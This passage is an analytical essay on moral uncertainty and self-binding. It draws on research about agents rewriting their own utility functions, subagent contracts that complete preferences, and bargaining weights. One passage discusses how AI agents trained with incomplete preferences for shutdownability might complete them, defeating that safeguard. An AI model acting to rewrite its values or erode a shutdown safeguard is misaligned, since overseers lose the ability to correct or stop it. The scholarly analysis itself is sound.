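| Kind of agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to rewriting |
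|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either version gives the same result | Wants values that are easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will really have | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess for reward and discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function. A hedonistic agent would give itself a function that assigns the maximum score of 1 to every situation, and would then have no reason to play well. A realistic agent would leave its function alone, because it would foresee that changing it would make its future self lose games, and its present function gives losing a low score.

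For a realistic agent, the value of an action is

Q₁(a) = E[u₁ + γV₁(π′)]

Here E is the expected value, u₁ is the score the present utility function gives the next step, and γ is the discount factor. The action installs the policy π′, and V₁(π′) is the value of following π′ as judged by the present utility function. If π′ would choose badly by that function's standards after something the agent might observe, installing it has a lower value than keeping the present policy, so an agent that chooses optimally won't install it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof covers only situations the agent can reach, so it allows a new policy that would act badly in others.

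The result assumes that the utility function doesn't change as the agent learns. Everitt and colleagues point out that if it does change, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. They attribute this point to Nate Soares.

Under MEC with fixed exchange rates, new evidence changes the agent's credences but not how it scores outcomes, whereas under My Favourite Theory, evidence can replace the theory the agent uses to score everything. An agent following My Favourite Theory can therefore see learning as a threat to what its current theory values, which is why the agent in Case Four would pay to avoid the argument.

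Alice could try to escape this by judging Friday's options by whichever theory will be her favourite on Friday. But that would make her like the hedonistic agent, because she would have a reason to take a pill that converted her to a theory on which everything she did scored 100. She would also be comparing scores from different theories, which My Favourite Theory was meant to avoid.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent cares only about what modifications lead to, not about the modifications themselves. Some moral theories conflict with this assumption. On a theory in which an open mind is valuable for its own sake, Alice would lose something by taking a pill to become a lifelong follower of Near, even if she never met another argument for Far.

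Their model also shows that binding and rewriting are closely related. Any policy is optimal under some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action follows the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that cannot bind itself could therefore adopt values that make it want to follow the plan.

### Would the theories contract into one utility function?

An agent that ranks options only when all its theories agree has incomplete preferences, because it has no preference when the theories conflict. It isn't indifferent in those cases, since making one option slightly better on every theory wouldn't make the agent prefer it.

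*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to bind or rewrite itself until its preferences are complete. Wentworth had previously held that incomplete preferences need not lead to any loss, but Soares persuaded him otherwise. The essay treats the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. In its example, two subagents, John and David, have to share a pizza.

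| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be left with mushroom. If a lack of preference counts as equal value, no utility function can represent the pair's preferences, because mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, yet pepperoni must score higher than mushroom.

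David and John can fix this with a contract in which each gives up one veto. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. In the other, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they keep what they have, which is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John on average. Without the vetoes, they make whichever swap is available, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. Both gain because they still get anchovy half the time but now get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half.

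If the second situation is twice as likely as the first, David gains nothing from the contract, because giving up both vetoes leaves his average at 2⅓. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto with probability ½ and John gives up his for certain, the chance of anchovy stays at ⅔, and each gains ⅓ of a unit.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the subagents will keep making contracts of this kind until the committee acts as if it had one utility function. If moral theories contracted in this way, they would give the agent a single ranking, as MEC with a fixed exchange rate already does. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch. They acknowledge that the subagents may need to agree about which offers are likely, and that the contract may have to specify a policy for new information rather than a fixed ranking.

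The argument matters for AI safety because Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but people can still shut them down. If such agents had a reason to complete their preferences, the safeguard might not last.

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the loss occurs because the committee vetoes swaps one at a time, without considering what might come next. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. An agent that has mushroom and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni won't finish with mushroom, even without a contract.

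Thornley then argues that if the agent can foresee the later offer, the Caprice Rule already prevents the loss. If it can't, it doesn't know that it is losing anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth answers that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can't be sure that anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley replies that the agent can treat the uncertain offer as a lottery and apply the rule to lotteries. The agent may still have no preference between the lottery and what it has.

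In his example, someone choosing a career cares about love and money, and thinks the right weight for love is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to money. An accountant's job scores 0 for love and 10 for money, while a musician's scores 10 for love and 0 for money. If love's weight is 0.4, accountancy wins by 6 to 4, and if it is 0.6, music wins by 6 to 4. Adding a little to the accountant's salary doesn't change which job wins at either weight. An agent unsure of the exchange rate between Near and Far could be in the same position.

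*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports Thornley with formal results. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that were strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that sophisticated agents following this rule never choose a plan that is worse by their own standards than another available plan, even under uncertainty. For naive agents, the proof also requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

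This leaves the agent with nothing to gain by completing its preferences, so it wouldn't give anything up to do so. But Thornley admits that an agent with a gap in its preferences may not mind filling it, because whichever option it came to prefer, it would be choosing something it had no objection to before. So it might not give anything up to keep its preferences incomplete either.

Petersen also asks whether the agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. It won't if it discovers further choices but no new outcomes. If it discovers new outcomes, some gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proves a limit on how many can. One commenter objected that the agent effectively completes its preferences when it picks a plan at the start, and then acts like any other agent with a single goal. Petersen replies that the choice of plan was arbitrary. Once a mule that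 can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

These replies work for an agent that has no preference at the moment when it could abandon its plan. They don't help the parliament or the agent that bargains afresh. In December, Near's delegates want to break the deal over Alice's bonus, and Petersen's rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, so the price of binding in that case is still 4.5.

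Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might also complete the preferences of an agent that never looks ahead. Thornley accepts that a designer could do this, but replies that a designer could also aim to keep the preferences incomplete. No published experiments seem to have tested whether trained AI systems would pay to bind or rewrite themselves to keep to their plans.

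### Obstacles to binding

No court can enforce a contract inside one agent. Suppose Alice has a device that will hold her to June's deal with probability r, and that Near's delegates will contest the bonus if the device fails. Far's delegates then expect 10r + 5(1 − r) from the deal, which is more than the 5.5 they expect without it only if r is greater than 0.1. They most need the device to work, but if it works half the time, they would give up at most 2 units for it. Near's delegates would give up as much as 4.75, which is more than they would give up for a perfect device, because they gain from the chance to cheat.

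The theories may also disagree about which plan the agent should bind itself to. In Case Two, T1's delegates could refuse the compromise and hold out for a 50:50 lottery between it and T1's own plan. That lottery is worth 4.3 on T1 and 3.4 on T2. Staying free is also worth 3.4 on T2, so T2's delegates would lose nothing by accepting. But they could likewise demand a 50:50 lottery between the compromise and T2's own plan. If neither side gives way before the argument arrives, the agent stays free and both sides miss the gain from binding. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee faces this kind of bargaining problem and could still end up with a dominated result if bargaining broke down. A follower of My Favourite Theory avoids the dispute because one theory decides alone.

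Finally, the agent might make a mistake while rewriting itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, take the model in which realistic agents make only harmless changes and drop the assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. At the start, their agent may pick any action whose expected discounted value is within a small margin ε of the best. They show that in the worst case the expected loss from step t onwards can reach

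ε / γᵗ⁻¹

until it equals the most that the agent could ever gain from that point, 1/(1 − γ).

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ at step t reduces today's expected value by only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. An agent that tolerates an error of ε today may therefore install a policy that loses far more later. For example, if γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and the agent can gain at most 1 unit per step, then the most it can gain from any point on is 10 units. It could lose about 0.1 units after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and all 10 after 66.

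Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong values or beliefs, or too low a discount factor. If the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, its loss never exceeds 0.2 in the same example. Such an agent keeps choosing well by its own nearly correct standards, so it has no reason to install a worse policy. This suggests that, for a morally uncertain agent, a slightly wrong exchange rate may be less dangerous than carelessness in choosing how to modify itself.

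These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at every step and that nobody can correct it. By today's standards the loss is never more than ε, so it looks small to someone who cares less about the future, but it matters to someone who introduced discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable. A device that controlled only Alice's December bonus would carry less risk, because it wouldn't affect her other decisions and would expire once she had spent the money.

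## What would the rewritten agent value, and would it still learn?

An agent that binds itself should at least choose a plan that no other available plan beats on every theory. If it does so and can mix plans by lottery, it will then act as though it used MEC with fixed exchange rates. Whether it still learns about morality depends on how it judged the plans when it bound itself.

### From an undominated plan to a weighted sum

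With two theories, we can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its expected values on T1 and T2. Suppose the agent can also pick a plan by lottery at the start and then stick to it. An even lottery between two plans lies midway between their points, so the achievable points fill a region without dents or holes.

If no plan beats plan p on both theories, p lies on the region's upper-right edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. Along the line, the sum

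w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

stays constant. Here V₁ and V₂ are expected values on the two theories, and w₁ and w₂ are weights, neither of them negative. No plan lies beyond the line, so p maximises this weighted sum. The reverse also holds, because a plan that beat p on both theories would have a larger sum. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves both directions for a machine that acts on behalf of two people.

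The table applies this to the four plans in Gustafsson's Case Two, with a shift of 0.1 in the agent's credences.

| Weight on T1 | Up at both nodes | Down at both nodes | Up at a, down at b | Down at a, up at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 4 | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.24 | 3.16 |

Going down at both nodes has the highest sum when T1's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Going up at both nodes does not have the highest sum for any weights.

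The proof depends on the lotteries. An agent that refuses to settle moral questions by chance could bind itself to a compromise that isn't the best option under any weighting of the theories, such as the earlier one worth 4 on each theory. Only a lottery between the two extremes beats that compromise on both theories.

### Credences inside the weights

We can write each weight as the agent's credence when it binds itself, multiplied by an exchange rate: wᵢ = P(Tᵢ) · rᵢ. Suppose the agent then learns E. The part of the weighted sum that concerns its next choice is

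Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · rᵢ · P(E | Tᵢ) · CWᵢ = P(E) · Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | E) · rᵢ · CWᵢ

The two sides are equal for the same reason as in the proof that MEC is consistent. The factor P(E) is the same for every option, so we can ignore it, which leaves MEC with updated credences and the original exchange rates. The bound agent is therefore a fixed-exchange-rate agent, which keeps to its plans and still responds to moral evidence.

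In Case Two, equal weights and equal starting credences give a rate of one to one. After an argument for T1, the effective weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent goes down because 4 is more than 3.4. If the shift had been 0.3, the agent would have gone up, as the resolute parliament would.

The result leaves a good deal open because, as Critch points out, a machine that serves one person and ignores the other also satisfies the condition. So does an agent that follows My Favourite Theory and binds itself to T1 alone. T2 then has a weight of zero, and multiplying zero by a higher credence still gives zero, so no argument for T2 can restore its influence.

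The weights can also leave options tied. At equal weights and credences, the clinic, the animal sanctuary and a coin toss between them all score the same. An agent that has bound itself to act on the first toss therefore needs a tie-breaking rule as well as a rate.

Finally, the same plan can be best at many rates. In Case Two, going down at both nodes is the best plan whenever one unit on T1 is worth between half a unit and two units on T2. A device that only enforces this plan doesn't need to specify the rate, but a rewrite does, because the agent will also use its new values for choices the plan didn't cover.

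### The rates implied by a Nash bargain

Nash bargaining picks out a particular rate. In the logarithmic form that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give, the rule maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ). The slope of log x is 1/x. Near the chosen plan, an extra unit on theory i therefore adds

pᵢ / (uᵢ* − dᵢ)

to the sum, where uᵢ* is the chosen plan's value on theory i. No small change in the available region can improve the total, and since the region has no dents, no large change can improve the sum weighted at these slopes either. The chosen plan is therefore also the best plan under MEC when each theory's exchange rate is one divided by its expected gain from the bargain.

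We can check this with the budget the agent divides after reading an argument. The best plan made beforehand gives the whole budget to whichever theory the argument favours, and is worth 0.8 on each theory. With a disagreement point of zero, each rate is 1/0.8 = 1.25. After an argument for T1, a unit of budget spent on T1 scores 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and a unit spent on T2 scores 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. MEC therefore gives the whole budget to T1, as the plan prescribed. An agent that bargains again departs from the plan because it recalculates the gains as well as the credences.

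Jenny's joint plan is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. It gains 19 on each theory, so the implied rate is again one to one. If she rewrites herself to use that rate, she no longer tosses a coin to decide about the money a month later.

### A bet over the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, reached the same mathematics from a different problem, in which two people commission a machine to act for both of them. The two people have different goals and beliefs, and each knows the other's beliefs but isn't persuaded by them.

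In their example, the machine will divide a cake between two people. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but the first is 90% sure that it will be red and the second is 90% sure that it will be green. If the machine gives their interests equal weight throughout, it cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. Both would prefer a bet in which the first person gets the whole cake if it is red and the second gets it if it is green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

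No fixed pair of weights gives both people 27, so the machine has to look at the cake and shift weight towards whoever predicted its colour better. Critch and Russell prove that whenever a plan can't be improved for one person without a loss to the other, each person's weight at any later point is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, implemented a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

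Replacing the two people with moral theories, and their forecasts with P(E | Tᵢ), gives the formula for the bound agent. The shift in weights that settles a bet between two people is ordinary learning for one uncertain agent. Critch notes that the weights could be read as credences about which utility function is correct. He finds this a bit unnatural, since it assumes a correlation between how the world works and what ought to be done. But he adds that a person who acted this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

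In the machine's case, someone who guesses the cake's colour correctly gains influence over every later decision, although the guess is no evidence about whose interests matter more. A morally uncertain agent, by contrast, should shift weight only when it learns something it regards as evidence for one of its theories. It will meet this condition if the probabilities come from its own credences. If Alice thinks the size of the universe has no bearing on whether Near is true, learning the size won't change her weights.

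When the two people have the same beliefs, their weights stay constant, and Critch and Russell's result reduces to the fixed weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem. A morally uncertain agent's weights would also stay constant if it treated each piece of moral evidence as equally likely whichever theory was true.

### Conditionalisation and imaging

An agent can treat evidence this way because of how it supposes a theory to be true. The calculations so far have used conditional credences, so each theory's representative expects the evidence to favour that theory.

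Under imaging, the alternative that Gustafsson considers, the agent takes each possible world in which T1 is false and moves its probability to the closest world in which T1 is true. This does not change the agent's view of which theory the coming news will favour. In his Case Three, where news will raise the agent's credence in one of two theories from 1/2 to 3/4, the chance of news favouring T1 stays at 1/2 even when the agent supposes that T1 is true. The values below are the same for both theories.

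| Plan in Case Three | Value by conditional credence | Value by imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Up after either piece of news | ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 |
| Down after either piece of news | ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4 |

An agent that plans by imaging but uses MEC at each node expects to go up but would prefer not to. It would give up to 1 unit on each theory to bind itself to go down. Once bound, it acts like an agent whose credences are frozen at 1/2, for which going down scores 4 at either node and going up scores 3. The formula for the weights gives the same result, because P(E | Tᵢ) is now equal for every theory and drops out.

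The strength of the evidence then makes no difference. In Case Two, going up at both nodes is worth 3 under imaging, however far the argument will move the agent's credences. Suppose the argument will raise the agent's credence in one of the theories to 0.99. Calculated with conditional credences, going up at both nodes is worth 4.96 on each theory, compared with 4 for going down, but an agent that plans by imaging would still bind itself to go down.

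The result is even stranger in the budget example, where three plans are each worth 0.5 on each theory when evaluated by imaging: following the argument, splitting the budget evenly, and giving everything to the theory that the argument counts against. The Nash rule ranks these plans equally, and if reading the argument used up any of the budget, the agent would choose not to read it.

Gustafsson rejects imaging because, if plan dominance used it, plan dominance would forbid going up in Case Three, even though MEC recommends it. He thinks MEC is plausible when theories can be compared without arbitrariness, so he concludes that the imaged version of plan dominance is not plausible.

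This may not persuade someone who already doubts MEC. A more direct objection is that imaging conflicts with the agent's own credences. The agent expects news for T1 to raise its credence in T1 to 3/4, so its credences give a probability of 3/8 to T1 being true and the news favouring T1. Imaging replaces this with 1/4, which treats the news as equally likely whether or not T1 is true. An agent can't accept that and also regard the news as evidence for T1. A defender of imaging could correctly reply that the truth of a moral theory doesn't cause anyone to publish a paper, but the agent is only estimating what it will read, and correlation is enough for that.

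Freezing one's credences does make sense if the coming change of mind won't involve learning. Suppose Alice is about to watch a film by an advertising agency that would have argued equally well for the other side if hired to. She knows the film will sway her, but it is equally likely to favour either theory, whichever is true. In this case conditional credence and imaging agree, and both favour her binding herself to her present credences. Before an agent binds itself, it has to judge which of its future changes of mind will be responses to evidence, and it may judge badly.

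### A single lasting goal

The rewritten agent's only goal is to maximise the weighted sum. A commenter on Wei Dai's puzzle about Tom and Eve proposed something similar. If a moral parliament can make deals, the commenter said, it could agree on a single goal to follow from then on, which would resolve the moral uncertainty at least formally. The goal would have to take account of facts discovered later. For the same reason, the commenter thought a parliament shouldn't redistribute influence unconditionally. Seats in a parliament, unlike money, can't be wasted in a way that leaves less to redirect later.

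According to one reply, sensitivity may not give the desired result. Tom's and Eve's delegates both support a deal that depends on a later discovery, but the deal still leads to the conclusion that troubled Dai.

The agent might learn about the size of the universe, which changes how much is at stake on each theory, or about morality, which changes the credences used to calculate the weights. Tom and Eve's deal responds only to the size of the universe. Suppose the universe is small, so that a dollar spent as either theory recommends is worth one unit on that theory. Suppose also that the agent counts one unit on Eve's theory as ten on Tom's. With equal credences, it spends its money Eve's way. If a convincing argument then lowers its credence in Eve's theory to 0.05, a dollar spent Eve's way scores 0.5 and a dollar spent Tom's way scores 0.95. The weighted sum now favours Tom, but the original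 deal would still give everything to Eve.

### What the rewrite leaves fixed

Even an agent that learns in this way can learn only about theories it had in mind when it rewrote itself. Suppose Alice adopts a weighted sum of Near and Far in June, and in November hears a convincing argument that suffering among wild animals matters more than anything either theory values. Her new values contain no exchange rate between the theory this argument supports and the other two. If she gives the new theory credence 0.3 and reduces the others in proportion, she can still trade Near against Far as before, but she has no way to trade either of them against the new theory.

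Her delegates have no motive to fix this in advance. Near's delegates welcome evidence about Near and Far because they assume that Near is true and expect to gain, but no delegate represents a theory that Alice has never thought of. In the budget example, suppose each representative thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a new theory will turn up and be given half the money. Admitting it lowers the expected value of the best plan from 0.8 to 0.76 on both theories, so both would vote to exclude new theories. Plan dominance allows this because it considers only theories in which the agent already has credence. If Alice thinks that the truth may lie outside her list, she has to reserve some influence for unknown theories herself, against the wishes of every delegate. She would also have to choose a procedure for setting the rates of new theories before knowing what they were.

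The exchange rates also come from a single moment. Suppose Alice strikes a Nash bargain over her £20 before she hears about the essay, and the disagreement point is the worst available value on each theory. She chooses lunch and two nets, which gains 9 on Near and 5 on Far, so one unit on Far counts as 9/5 = 1.8 units on Near. If she waits until she knows the essay is coming and bargains over plans, she chooses to follow the essay. That gains about 8.2 on Near and 8.9 on Far, so one unit on Far counts as about 0.92 units on Near.

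These rates would guide every later choice. If Alice came to think the two theories equally likely and had to choose between one unit on Near and one unit on Far, she would follow Far at the earlier rate and Near at the later one. Gustafsson objects to resolute choice because no point in time deserves special authority over later ones. The same objection applies to an agent that fixes its exchange rates on the day it happens to rewrite itself.

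Poor evidence does more damage to an agent that has fixed its actions than to one that has fixed its values. Suppose Alice binds herself on Wednesday to buy four nets if the essay favours Far. It does, but on Friday she discovers that its author invented the central example, and her credence in Far falls back to 0.45. The four nets now have an expected choiceworthiness of 4.5, compared with 7.2 for lunch and two nets, but she still has to buy them. If she had fixed only her exchange rate, she could have bought lunch and two nets.

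An agent with a fixed rate can still have a mistaken view of what counts as evidence. If it takes the popularity of a theory as a strong sign of truth, it will update in the wrong direction. Critch raises a related problem for his two people. His model gives more weight to whoever predicts better, and assumes that they have already considered each other's views and still disagree. In practice, one of them may know something useful and want more influence in return for sharing it.

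### Binding agreements between people

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines whether people, companies and states should commit early or late. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) It considers the run-up to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI might speed up technical and intellectual progress enormously. Some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. This counts against the common view that lasting agreements should wait until people know more and have reflected on their values.

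In one of its examples, two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and leaving the other with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, this gamble is worth only as much as 100 guaranteed units, while an even split would guarantee each 5,000. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side gets enough to match the gamble. It is 98% of the total at even odds, about 60% if one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, and about 9% at 0.99. Forethought shows that news can only reduce the surplus on average, so the two sides should expect to lose some of it by waiting.

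Deals can also depend on a moral question. Ava and Ben think there is a 10% chance that a totalist view of value is correct. If it is, Ava thinks each unit of resources does 100 times as much good, while Ben values resources equally in either case. Each has 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all of his if the view proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4, and the expected good Ava can do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Unlike the cake bet, this deal doesn't rely on a disagreement about the odds, because Ava and Ben differ only in what they care about. Forethought suggests that they could settle the question by agreeing on its wording and putting it to an AI model they both trust.

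The main argument against early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

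Forethought considers several safeguards, including tests of understanding, limits on how much anyone can stake, and a way to void deals that were unwise when people made them. It doubts that any of these is foolproof, but thinks that allowing some deals with safeguards would be much better than allowing none. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between great powers, though it regards this as the least tractable kind.

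Forethought's rule for voiding deals would be useful to a single agent. Lloyd's procedure cancels any insurance a theory has against what the agent later learns, whereas Forethought's rule would void a deal only if a party had seriously misjudged it, given what was knowable at the time. Tom and Eve's deal would survive the discovery that the universe is small, because both knew this was possible when they agreed, but not the discovery that Tom's representative had misplaced a decimal point. Forethought asks who should decide such cases. The question is especially awkward for a single agent, because the judge would be its later self, which may be looking for an excuse to drop the plan.

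A time limit would help with theories the agent hasn't thought of. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources were. But Forethought warns that a deal can break down as its end approaches, because each side starts preparing for the next negotiation. Delegates who expected a review in December might behave in November much as they would without a deal.

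For a single agent, limiting the stakes reduces the gain from binding along with the risk. In the budget example, binding the whole budget gains 0.12 on each theory, and we supposed that a mistake would waste half the money. If the agent binds only half of its budget, it gains 0.06 and risks wasting a quarter of the money. Both are halved, so binding is still worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below about 19%. A limit matters when a large loss is more than proportionally worse than a small one, for example because the agent could never earn the money back.
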